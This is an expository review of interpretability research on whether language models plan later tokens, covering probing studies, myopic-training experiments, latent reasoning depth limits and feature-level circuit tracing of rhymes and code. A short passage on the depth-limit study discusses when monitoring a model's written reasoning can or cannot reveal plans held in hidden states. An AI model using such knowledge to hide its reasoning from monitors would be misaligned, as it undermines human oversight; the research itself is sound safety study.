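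Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference. The researchers warn against treating mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within the same experiment. Their method still leaves some choices that could affect the result, because the estimate depends on how the trained compressor groups the states.

### Counting in twos

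Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 shows why none of these results is enough to prove that a model plans. Suppose the model has just written 4. Its hidden state needs to represent only the current number and the rule "add two". A probe trained on enough sequences will learn that a state representing 4 is followed by 10 three steps later, but the model doesn't need to represent 10 until it reaches 8.

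Such a model would do well on every measure above. A linear map could recover its next four outputs, and transplanting its hidden state into a blank context could make it continue the sequence there. If the sequences began at different numbers, early and late states would also share a lot of information. These results would be the same if the model had prepared the number 10 in advance.

In the studies of real text, the prompt can make what comes later predictable in the same way. The ParaScopes prompts specified a type of text, a title, a list of topics and an approximate length. A state that only summarises this request will beat a blank context, which contains no request. It would also produce the kind of errors the researchers found. The prompt for the poetry conference text probably named the event, but the model may not have chosen the city until it wrote that part.

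Several of Dong and colleagues' targets have the same problem. A question about why oceans matter tends to get a long answer, a complicated maths problem needs more steps than a simple one, and harder exam questions produce more wrong answers. A probe that detects only the kind of question could therefore predict answer length, number of steps and correctness without detecting anything the model had decided. Testing on a second dataset doesn't rule this out, because complicated problems need more steps there too.

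Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe could infer a plan that isn't in the hidden states.

### Controls for what the probe learns

The usual check is a control task with random labels, such as an arbitrary category for each word in the vocabulary. A probe that predicts the random labels nearly as well as the real ones can memorise arbitrary labels, so we can learn little about the hidden states from its score on the real labels.

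This check works when the same words appear in both the training and the test data, but no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels for prompts it has never seen. The check also fails to detect a probe that learns a real association, such as the one between financial records and accountants, because random labels destroy that association.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested probes of different sizes on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task. The probes predicted the model's upcoming moves from its hidden states. The best one predicted the next move with 66% accuracy. For a sequence of five moves, the best accuracy was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

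On states saved after the model had written out its reasoning, a two-layer probe did better than a four-layer one. This makes it less likely that the probes were finding the route themselves, because in that case larger probes should have done consistently better. But a larger probe can also do worse because it overfits its training data. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat here, since someone heading for a goal often makes the same move several times in a row.

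The most direct control gives a second predictor only the text that the model has seen. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a study of 2,000 stories by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Every story began from the same request, "Write a long story", so the predictors could not use differences between requests to predict later text.

A language model divided the stories into 23,355 events, about 12 per story. It labelled each event by whether the event changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world, and an event could have more than one label. Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on vectors that a separate text-embedding model produced from the story so far. They embedded the text once as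 a whole and once in parts, averaging the parts' vectors.

In all four models, probes on the hidden states predicted at least four further events better than a constant guess based on how common each label is. They significantly beat the text-only predictors for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a 0-to-1 score of how well a probe ranks the right cases first. At two or more events ahead, no model's probes significantly beat both text-only predictors.

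A study with only the first baseline would have reported lookahead of four or more events, but the second baseline showed that most of it could come from what the story had already made likely. The result for the next event is more interesting because the hidden states provided information that the embeddings did not. Jung and colleagues note that the text may still contain this information in a form that their embeddings and linear probes missed.

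They also tested whether a direction found by a probe could change the story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction for relationship events at high strength raised their share and subtracting it lowered their share, though the writing got somewhat worse. The same method did not give comparable control in Gemma-4-31B, which had the highest probe scores of the four models.

### Replacing the state that predicts the animal

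Hanna and Ameisen re-tested one of Dong and colleagues' results with an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases, usually 600 or more, with one of the four most common animals, and trained probes only on states from the last token of the prompt.

The probing result replicated in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model both studies used, where the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.) The result therefore can't be due to the extra training examples that Dong and colleagues took from later in the answer. Among the newer Qwen3 models, the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions scored close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

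Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the hidden states at the first prompt's last token with those from the second, at every layer, and let the model write. If the information the probes found there determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%.

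This is strong evidence against the idea that the last state alone carries the choice. The replacement covered every layer, so the researchers could not have missed the choice by patching the wrong one. But they left the rest of the first prompt in place, and the model could still attend to it. The model may have used the story's opening to choose the animal only when it had to name one. The state at the end of the prompt would then have reflected only what the opening made likely. Or the model may have stored the choice across several positions, and the patch changed only one of them. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they might have needed to intervene on more features, and note that the patch worked better in Llama-3 than in the other models.

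They also doubt that the task requires a plan. One model continued a story about polishing a car with "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Almost any small animal would fit that sentence, so the model didn't need to fit the earlier words to "fox" in particular. Even a successful patch would have shown only forward planning.

### The case for calling it planning

Dong and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They give the example of a model that must answer yes or no in the language of the question. A probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting French, even if the model hadn't decided on an answer. They therefore count a property as planned only if the next token doesn't reveal it. For the same reason, their multiple-choice prompts ask for an explanation before the answer. This keeps the probe from relying on the first word of the answer, but it could still rely on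 cues in the prompt.

Later text can be predictable from the prompt and still be planned. When a model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole answer, so a definition of planning that excluded anything determined by the prompt would mean that no such model could plan. A better test is how much of the answer the model has worked out by the time it finishes reading the prompt. A multiple-choice question, for example, may have only one correct answer, but a reader still has to solve the question to find it. Dong and colleagues' probes for animals and answer options stopped improving at about 32 hidden units. A network that small could hardly answer common-sense questions from raw text, so the model had probably already done most of the work of answering them.

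This argument is convincing for multiple-choice answers but much weaker for length or subject, because a simple summary of the request is enough to predict those. It also doesn't show that the model uses the early answer. The model could work out that the answer is B while reading the question, write an explanation based on the question alone, and then work out B again at the end.

Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Pochinkov and colleagues define it as the presence of decodable information about later content, and leave the mechanism open. Their results do show planning by that definition, but so would the hidden states of a model that counts in twos, because each number determines the ones after it. Someone who wants to monitor or change what a model is about to write needs the causal claim that this information affects the later text, which Dong and colleagues leave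 to future work.

The multiple-choice task would test that claim better than the animal story, because a good explanation has to lead up to the chosen option. Researchers could replace the states that encode B with states that encode C, across the whole question if necessary, while leaving the visible text unchanged. If the explanation then supported C from its first sentence, the early answer would have shaped it. If it still supported B, the probe would have found an answer that the model didn't use.

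## Training experiments on preparing for later tokens

A hidden state may help a model write a later word because training rewarded the model for preparing that word, or it may help without any such reward. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared these two explanations by changing how models learn.

In the accountant sentence, the state at "financial" probably represents something about finance, because this helps the model predict "records". The same information later helps it predict "accountant". Wu and colleagues use the word "breadcrumbs" for information that a model computes to predict the next token and that happens to be useful at later positions. At "records", the model can predict the next word, "is", fairly easily, so it could use some of its layers to work out which occupation fits the description. That wouldn't improve its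 prediction of "is", but later positions could use the result through attention. They call this pre-caching.

### How a later error trains an earlier state

Training changes a model's weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the real next token a low probability. Every position uses the same weights $\theta$, but we can imagine that position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The gradient, which shows how the total loss responds to small changes in the weights, then splits into one term for each pair of positions:

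$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The LessWrong post *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024) suggests picturing each term as the change in the loss at $j$ when we alter the weights slightly at position $i$ alone.

The terms with $i = j$ train each position to predict its own next token, and the terms with $j > i$ train it to help later positions. If the model gives "accountant" too little probability at "an", the error passes back through attention to the state at "is", and from there to the weights that produced it. In an earlier post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) concluded from this that a model will give up some accuracy on the next token to do better on later ones. Caspar Oesterheld added in the comments that this trade-off depends on limited capacity, since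 a large enough model could do both.

Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training removes the terms with $j > i$. The model still attends to earlier states and learns what to look up in them, but an error at "an" no longer changes how it computes the state at "is". Breadcrumbs remain, but training no longer rewards pre-caching. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's loss.

### A task that needs preparation

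To check that ordinary training can produce pre-caching, Wu and colleagues designed a task that is very hard without it. The model reads random numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and has to output, at each position:

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second input shows which case applies. The efficient method is to compute and store $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, even though the current output never needs it, so that later positions can add up the stored values. A model that hasn't stored them has to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

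They trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences for each value of $p$ and divided each loss by $p$ to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 after this division.

| $p$ | Chance that no later position needs a given sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
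| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models stored the sines even when nine out of ten would go unused. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the state after the first layer, and the sines from earlier positions only after the second, as expected if the models used the efficient method. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship. More training probably wouldn't have helped the myopic models. One of the researchers told the post's author that their loss stayed at its initial level for the whole run, while the ordinary models' loss was near zero for most of it.

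### Multiplication

The second test used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained from scratch on 10 million multiplications of numbers with up to eight digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The ordinary and myopic models were both nearly perfect when one of the numbers had three digits or fewer. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the ordinary model scored 99% and the myopic model 26%. Neither could multiply two eight-digit numbers.

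The digits of a random number are hard to predict, so computation at their positions is useful mainly for preparing the answer. Wu and colleagues tested this idea by padding numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten. A padding zero adds no information but gives the model another position at which to compute. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, but the myopic model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps because the longer input made it harder for attention to find the right digits.

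### Ordinary text

On natural language the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million web passages of 64 tokens each:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

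The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the ordinary model typically gave the real next token about 13% more probability than the myopic model did. Access to earlier positions reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model kept 94% of that benefit. On a sample of longer texts, the myopic model predicted better at the first few positions, where it could use all its computation for the next token, and worse after that.

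Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs. The myopic model may need more training steps than the ordinary one, but that would widen the measured gap between them, so it can't explain why the gap is small.

Wu and colleagues then ran the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size, and benchmark scores showed a similar pattern. The design is weaker here because they had too little text to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from public checkpoints. Those models had already learned whatever pre-caching ordinary training had rewarded, and some of it may have survived the myopic training, which would make the gap too small. Switching a trained model to a new objective may also have damaged it in other ways, which would make the gap too large, possibly more so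 for larger models.

janus had reported the same trend a year earlier from informal runs with four sizes of model, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The cost of myopic training was minimal at the smallest size and grew from there. The post gives no figures and warns readers not to treat the result as strong evidence, but these runs apparently didn't start from ordinary checkpoints, so they make it a little more likely that the Pythia trend is real.

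### What a small gap can and cannot show

A small gap shows that a model can predict text almost as well without pre-caching, but the ordinary model may still pre-cache. Wu and colleagues point out that it might lose a lot of accuracy on current tokens and gain slightly more on later ones, leaving a small difference overall. In the third row of the table, a model that could focus on the next token while reading the ordinary model's states improved the loss by only 0.02. Any preparation for later tokens therefore did little harm to GPT-2's next-token predictions, at least on average.

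A small average gap can still include large gaps on a few tokens. An average of 0.12 nats over all tokens could come from a gap of 1.2 nats on one token in ten and none on the rest. Rhymes at the ends of lines are rarer than that in web text, so a model could depend on pre-caching for every rhyme with little effect on the average.

The gap also doesn't measure forward or backward planning. If a model works out "accountant" at "is" to choose between "a" and "an", this helps with the next token. Myopic training rewards that as much as ordinary training does, so even a gap of zero would be compatible with backward planning. But myopic training gives no direct reward for forward planning alone, such as representing "Austin" at "Texas" before writing "is". Conversely, the stored sines are pre-caching, but they aren't a plan to write a particular output.

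Ordinary pre-training also doesn't reward a model for steering the text towards words that are easier to predict. As janus explains, the training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next. Learning to write "an" because "accountant" is coming helps in training only because the people who wrote "an" had such a noun in mind.

Larger models may have more capacity to prepare for later tokens without losing accuracy on the current one. The gap could then grow with scale while the loss of accuracy on the current token stayed small, but Wu and colleagues measured that loss only in GPT-2. Hanna and Ameisen found that only Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded on tasks such as choosing the article before "accountant". Those models are more than 100 times larger than the GPT-2 model in this experiment, so its small gap is weak evidence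 about them.

### A third source of unused information

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated myopic training and added another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. Because a model uses the same weights at every position, a computation it learns where it helps predict the next token will also run at positions where it doesn't help. A model that learns to work out occupations before "a" or "an" might also work them out at "records", without any reward for preparing there.

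They tested this with sequences that began with ten random tokens and continued with copies of whichever token had been most common. During the random part, knowing the most common token so far doesn't help predict the next one. They removed circuit sharing by giving the two parts separate weights. During the random part, probes recovered the most common token so far least reliably in models with neither circuit sharing nor pre-caching. Restoring either one made it easier to recover.

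In a second task, the model had to find which tokens had most often followed "A". Myopic models never learned it. The task needs two attention steps, and the first, which records that the previous token was "A", is useful only to the second. A large myopia gap may therefore come from the loss of basic lookup circuits rather than anything like a plan.

On simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues had found on web text. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because Rofin and colleagues used different text and models with only four layers. Their method, as they describe it, also stops the weights that produce keys and values from learning from errors on later tokens, whereas Wu and colleagues' method allows this. The myopic models still represented parts of speech and grammatical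 relations about as well as the ordinary ones, so simple syntax evidently doesn't need pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues also studied a finished model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They removed features one at a time and divided each feature's effect on later predictions by its effect on the next prediction. Features with unusually high or low ratios were more likely to concern code, mathematics or text structure. Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, which they note *Future Lens* had also done. Features with the most delayed effects contributed less to these maps than features with immediate effects.

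They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It suggests that decoding later tokens from a hidden state mostly picks up information the model computed for the next token. But a linear map would miss stored intermediate results that, like the sines, need further processing before they indicate a word. This kind of predictor may therefore be unable to use the features that prepare for later text.

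### Cutting the signal between layers

The same kind of experiment can test whether models prepare for later layers, instead of later tokens. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divided models into blocks of layers and blocked gradients between the blocks, so that no layer could learn to help a later block. With four blocks, this raised the loss by 0.074 to 0.132 nats in a model with 125 million parameters, depending on the training objective, and by 0.062 to 0.112 nats in one with 400 million. The first block alone came close to the loss of the whole stack. These models had learned to predict the next token in early layers instead of preparing useful features for later ones.

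### How many steps fit before one token

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how many steps of a plan a model can learn to carry out before it writes any tokens. In their task, several branches of equal length start from one node of a graph. For example, the model might read the connections 8–1, 5–7, 2–9, 4–8, 7–2 and 5–4, in that shuffled order, and have to name only the first node after 5 on the path from 5 to 9. The answer is 7, which the model can find by working back from 9 to 2, then 7, then 5.

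The depth is the number of connections between the start and the target, three in this example. Both neighbours of the start look alike, so a model that doesn't trace the route can only guess. Xu and colleagues credited a model with a given depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of five branch counts, from 2 to 10. They trained each model on one depth at a time and supervised only the answer, so the model never saw intermediate steps or easier problems to build on.

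| Model | Greatest depth learned in training |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 |

No model learned depth six. Making the small transformer wider or giving it up to four times as many layers didn't get it past depth three. Models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to chance when the task's depth increased by one.

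Models could still carry out a strategy at depths where they couldn't discover it. After training on depth five, Qwen3-32B beat guessing at depth eight. Xu and colleagues report an overall limit of eight at test, but one of their detailed results has GPT-4o reaching four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine. GPT-5.4, which they couldn't fine-tune, reached depth seven with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off.

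The limit of five therefore applies to what models can learn from final answers alone. Models that Xu and colleagues taught to write out the route backwards solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. In an earlier study, small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs handled at least 15 steps without writing any down.

The exact figure of five is less certain than the general pattern. GPT-4o trained on only 100 examples per setting, and the 32-billion-parameter models on 2,000, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer. At depth five, GPT-4o learned graphs with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but not 4, while Qwen3-32B learned only those with 4 and 5. Task difficulty can't explain these gaps, so chance probably affects whether a model learns the strategy in a given training run. With more runs or more data, a model might learn it at depth six.

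Xu and colleagues argue that these limits support monitoring a model's written reasoning, because a model that can't plan deeply in its hidden states has to write its plan down. Training on mixed depths succeeded, which weakens that argument, since ordinary training data also contains easy and hard versions of many problems.

### Depth is not distance

Depth here measures the steps a model needs to work out an answer, so a depth of five doesn't mean it looks five words ahead. In the graph task, the answer is the next token, and the intermediate nodes are steps toward it, like "Texas" in the question about Dallas. Choosing a rhyme before starting a line of verse might take only one or two steps, even if the rhyme is ten words away.

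Text also gives a model several positions to work at, as the padding zeros did in the multiplication test. The small transformer's input puts the start and target after all the connections, so the model has almost no positions left for tracing the route once it has read the target. Adding filler tokens after the target and comparing ordinary with myopic training would show whether pre-caching lets a model exceed the depth it can reach at a single position.

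## Features that stand for a word not yet written

Training experiments compare whole models, so they can't show whether a particular model has a representation of "accountant" when it reaches "is". To look for one, researchers split the model's internal activity into features and trace which ones contribute to an output. They can then switch off a feature that seems to represent a later word and check whether the model still writes that word and whether the words before it change.

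### Splitting activity into features

One way to find features is to train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one of the model's feedforward networks. If $m$ is the vector that enters the feedforward network, the transcoder works in two steps:

$$z = f\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,m + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Feedforward}(m) \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

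The function $f$ sets weak entries to zero, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training penalises large activations as well as errors in the imitation, so only a few features are active at once. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen3 models have 163,840 features per layer. A feature's direction is its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$.

A sparse autoencoder has the same two steps but reconstructs its input. Its features describe the activity at one place in the model, while a transcoder's features describe how a feedforward network turns its input into its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one.

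Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, by projecting its direction onto the vocabulary, or both. The two methods can give different labels.

### Linking features into a graph

To see how features interact, Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's feedforward networks with the transcoder. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

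For any single prompt, they can make the match exact by adding back whatever the transcoder missed, in the form of "error nodes" that have no interpretation. They also hold the attention weights and the scaling in each normalisation at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, where the contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is its activation times a fixed weight:

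$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph, or feature circuit, shows the contributions between nodes as arrows that run from the prompt's tokens to the output. Suppose a feature promoting "an" receives 2.0 from an "accountant" feature, 1.5 from a feature for "an article comes next" and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 3.0, and the graph predicts that switching off "accountant" would reduce it to 1.0. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

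The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the imitation can produce the same output through different steps. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model. The graph also takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about a rhyme moved from the end of one line to the next, but not why an attention head attended to that position. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organisations add in a joint review that each graph explains a single prompt and that there are sometimes too many error nodes to trace the circuit.

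### Why couplets suit the question

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line limits the last word of the second but usually leaves several choices, and the rhyme's position is known in advance. At the line break, the next token starts the second line, so a feature for the rhyme word at that point is unlikely to be an ordinary next-word prediction. Researchers can use the words between the line break and the rhyme to test whether the model leads up to a particular ending, and they can score thousands of rhymes automatically with a pronouncing dictionary.

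Since a model can also write a good couplet by improvising, researchers still need to find a representation of the rhyme and change it.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the attribution graph back from "rabbit", expecting to find that the model had improvised by combining features for sound and meaning at the last word.

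Important parts of the circuit were at the line break, six words before "rabbit". There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These contributed to "say rabbit" features just before the last word, which promoted "rabbit".

The researchers then changed the features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit". That was the other candidate in the graph, so the effect was more specific than a general disruption of the poem. They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

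This result also suggests that the "green" feature wasn't simply an instruction to say "green" next. An instruction like that should have had its strongest effect just before the final word, but adding the feature there did nothing. The feature was also active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Claude therefore seems to represent a planned word the way it ordinarily represents that word, and separate features later turn this representation into output.

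The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit the other ending, which Nainani and colleagues quote as "a powerful habit". Lindsey and colleagues regenerated the whole line 500 times per experiment to estimate how often each ending occurred, and found that the line's structure changed along with its last word. These changes meet the requirement for backward planning.

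To test more than one poem, they added either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases:

| First line ends in | Original second line ends in | With "green" added | With "rabbit" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gentle light" | "peaceful night" | "verdant green" | "a lone white rabbit" |
| "raindrops fall" | "enchanting us all" | "wet and green" | "a timid hare" |

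The steered lines suit their new endings but no longer rhyme. The added feature was strong enough to override the rhyme, so the 70% doesn't measure how much influence a plan has when the model forms it unaided. The last example, which the researchers list as a success, ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit". At least in that case, the feature influenced the line's meaning without determining its final word.

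Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned ahead. Across all the kinds of prompt they tried, the graphs gave satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and the published cases come from those successes. The model and transcoder are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same system.

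### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To test whether it had planned "habit", they applied their two criteria to features from sparse autoencoders. A feature's projection onto the vocabulary has to list the later word, and suppressing the feature has to remove that word and change some of the words leading up to it.

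They first find a set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token, usually 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position. They discard those whose projection doesn't list a word from later in the output, and group the rest by layer, position and target word. Then they suppress each group, which contains about 50 features on average, and regenerate the text. If a group passes, they work backwards to find the earliest position where it matters.

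No features in Gemma's line met both criteria at any point. The circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvises, with cues from sound and theme combining late. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this mechanism in Claude but did not. One couplet can't establish that Gemma never plans a rhyme, but it shows that a model can write a successful rhyme without the mechanism found in Claude.

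### Mixed results on code

The results on programming were mixed. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 problems that instruction-tuned Gemma solved from a set of basic Python exercises. They classified the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. Some were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, and others because suppression turned the output into nonsense.

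In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the second item. Its solution contained `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 selects that item. At `sorted`, eleven tokens before the 1, the researchers found a first-layer feature whose projection onto the vocabulary had "1" as its top token. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket after `marks` instead of writing a comma, and the solution failed. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it planned to write the 1.

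The intervention shows that the feature affected the code, but it is less clear what the model was planning. Closing the bracket removes the whole second argument, including `key` and `lambda`. A feature that only indicated another argument was coming would give the same result. The claim that the model was planning the 1 in particular therefore depends on the projected label.

A case from another problem is more convincing. The model had to form the largest number from a list of digits, and it began by sorting them with `digits.sort()`. Just before it wrote `digits`, a feature in layer 17 promoted "sort". Suppressing that feature made the model start with `max_num` instead and never sort the list. Writing `digits` makes sense as preparation for "sort", much as writing "an" does for "accountant".

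The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In some failures it seemed to plan for the wrong token. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves existing planning instead of creating it. However, they chose only problems that the tuned model had solved, so the base model was bound to look worse. The planning problems may also have been harder than the improvisation problems.

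### When a projection supplies the label

The first criterion uses the logit lens on features, so it is subject to the lens's errors. If a feature promotes a later word only after further layers have transformed it, the feature's direct projection may not list that word. The procedure then discards the feature without testing its influence on later text, so the causal criterion can't correct the error. This weakens the finding that Gemma didn't plan "habit".

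The causal criterion helps rule out coincidental matches. If "habit" appears in a feature's projection by accident, suppressing the feature usually won't remove "habit" from the output, so the procedure will reject the feature. But Nainani and colleagues found some features that passed both tests even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens was a later word and the others seemed unrelated to the task. They suggest that such features represent several things at once.

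The tuned model's solution to the tetrahedral problem shows how a feature can pass a suppression test even though its label is misleading. The formula contains $(n+2)$, and the researchers trace a plan for its "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", token 18 of the prompt. When they suppressed that feature, the model wrote a recursive function instead, and the "2" disappeared. But at "find", the model hasn't yet read which number it has to find. Attention can't look ahead, so the state there would be the same for any task with the same wording up to that point. The feature evidently affected how the model wrote its solution, but it can't have represented a plan for the 2 in this formula.

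Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran into a related problem when testing the Claude result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin used open cross-layer transcoders for these models to look for features whose directions pointed towards rhyming words. At each position in turn, Jacopin then suppressed features for the poem's natural rhyme and added one for a different rhyme.

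When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, the intervention worked only at the final position or, in one of seven test settings, the position before it, and never at a line break. It raised the new word's probability to 48% and 85% in two settings, but the probability stayed below 1% in the other five. Random features also tended to have their greatest effect at the final position, though that effect was much smaller. The location of the effect therefore reflects how close the intervention is to the output and doesn't show where the model chose the rhyme. Jacopin's earlier *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) presented a similar effect as a replication of the Claude result, but according to a later correction, the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

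Jacopin then let the models write the whole last line while steering at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with a feature for "around" made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. The number of lines ending in a different word that rhymed with "around" rose only from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

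This is how a feature that promotes a word as the next output should behave. Searching by projection favours such features, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished line. Jacopin also checked every active feature at the line breaks and found no concentration of rhyme features there, but this check also used projections. Jacopin therefore describes the result as a limit on where the Claude finding holds, not as a refutation. Researchers can avoid relying on feature labels by replacing whole hidden states, as *Where's the Plan?* does for couplets.

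### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied a much shorter plan in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their test contained 458 descriptions of occupations and objects, 353 with answers that take "a" and 105 with answers that take "an". Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to show the model what kind of answer to give.

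Recall is the share of cases needing a given article in which the model chose it. Every model had a recall above 80% for "a", but "a" is the more common article, so a model can often get it right by default. The two smallest models always chose "a". Recall for "an" rose with model size and passed 80% only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

In a second task, the model had to do arithmetic to choose the right verb. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", it should write "is" because the word after the verb is "1". Small models usually wrote "are". Yet when given the wrong verb, they still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models chose "is" every time.

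In the circuits for "an", features for the planned noun fed into features that promote the article. To find these planning features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features active at "is" whose projection promoted the noun or its beginning, or for which the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. A search by projection alone would miss a feature that represents "accountant" without directly promoting the word, but checking the top texts can catch it.

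They then changed these features and measured the probability of the correct article:

| Intervention at "is" | Effect on the correct article |
|---|---|
| Set planning features to zero where the model was right | Makes "an" less likely, with little effect on "a" |
| Multiply planning features by five where the model was wrong | Makes "an" much more likely, with almost no effect on "a" |
| Multiply the same number of random active features by five | No improvement |
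| Multiply planning features by five but freeze all other features | Harms as often as it helps |

The difference between the articles makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs the noun only to write "an" instead. The control shows that amplifying a few random features isn't enough.

Most of the "accountant" feature's effect on the article must pass through later features, including those that promote "a" or "an", because the effect became much weaker when the other features were frozen. Freezing them leaves the feature's direct path to the output open. If the feature raised the score of "an" mainly because its direction resembled the unembedding column for "an", most of the effect would have remained.

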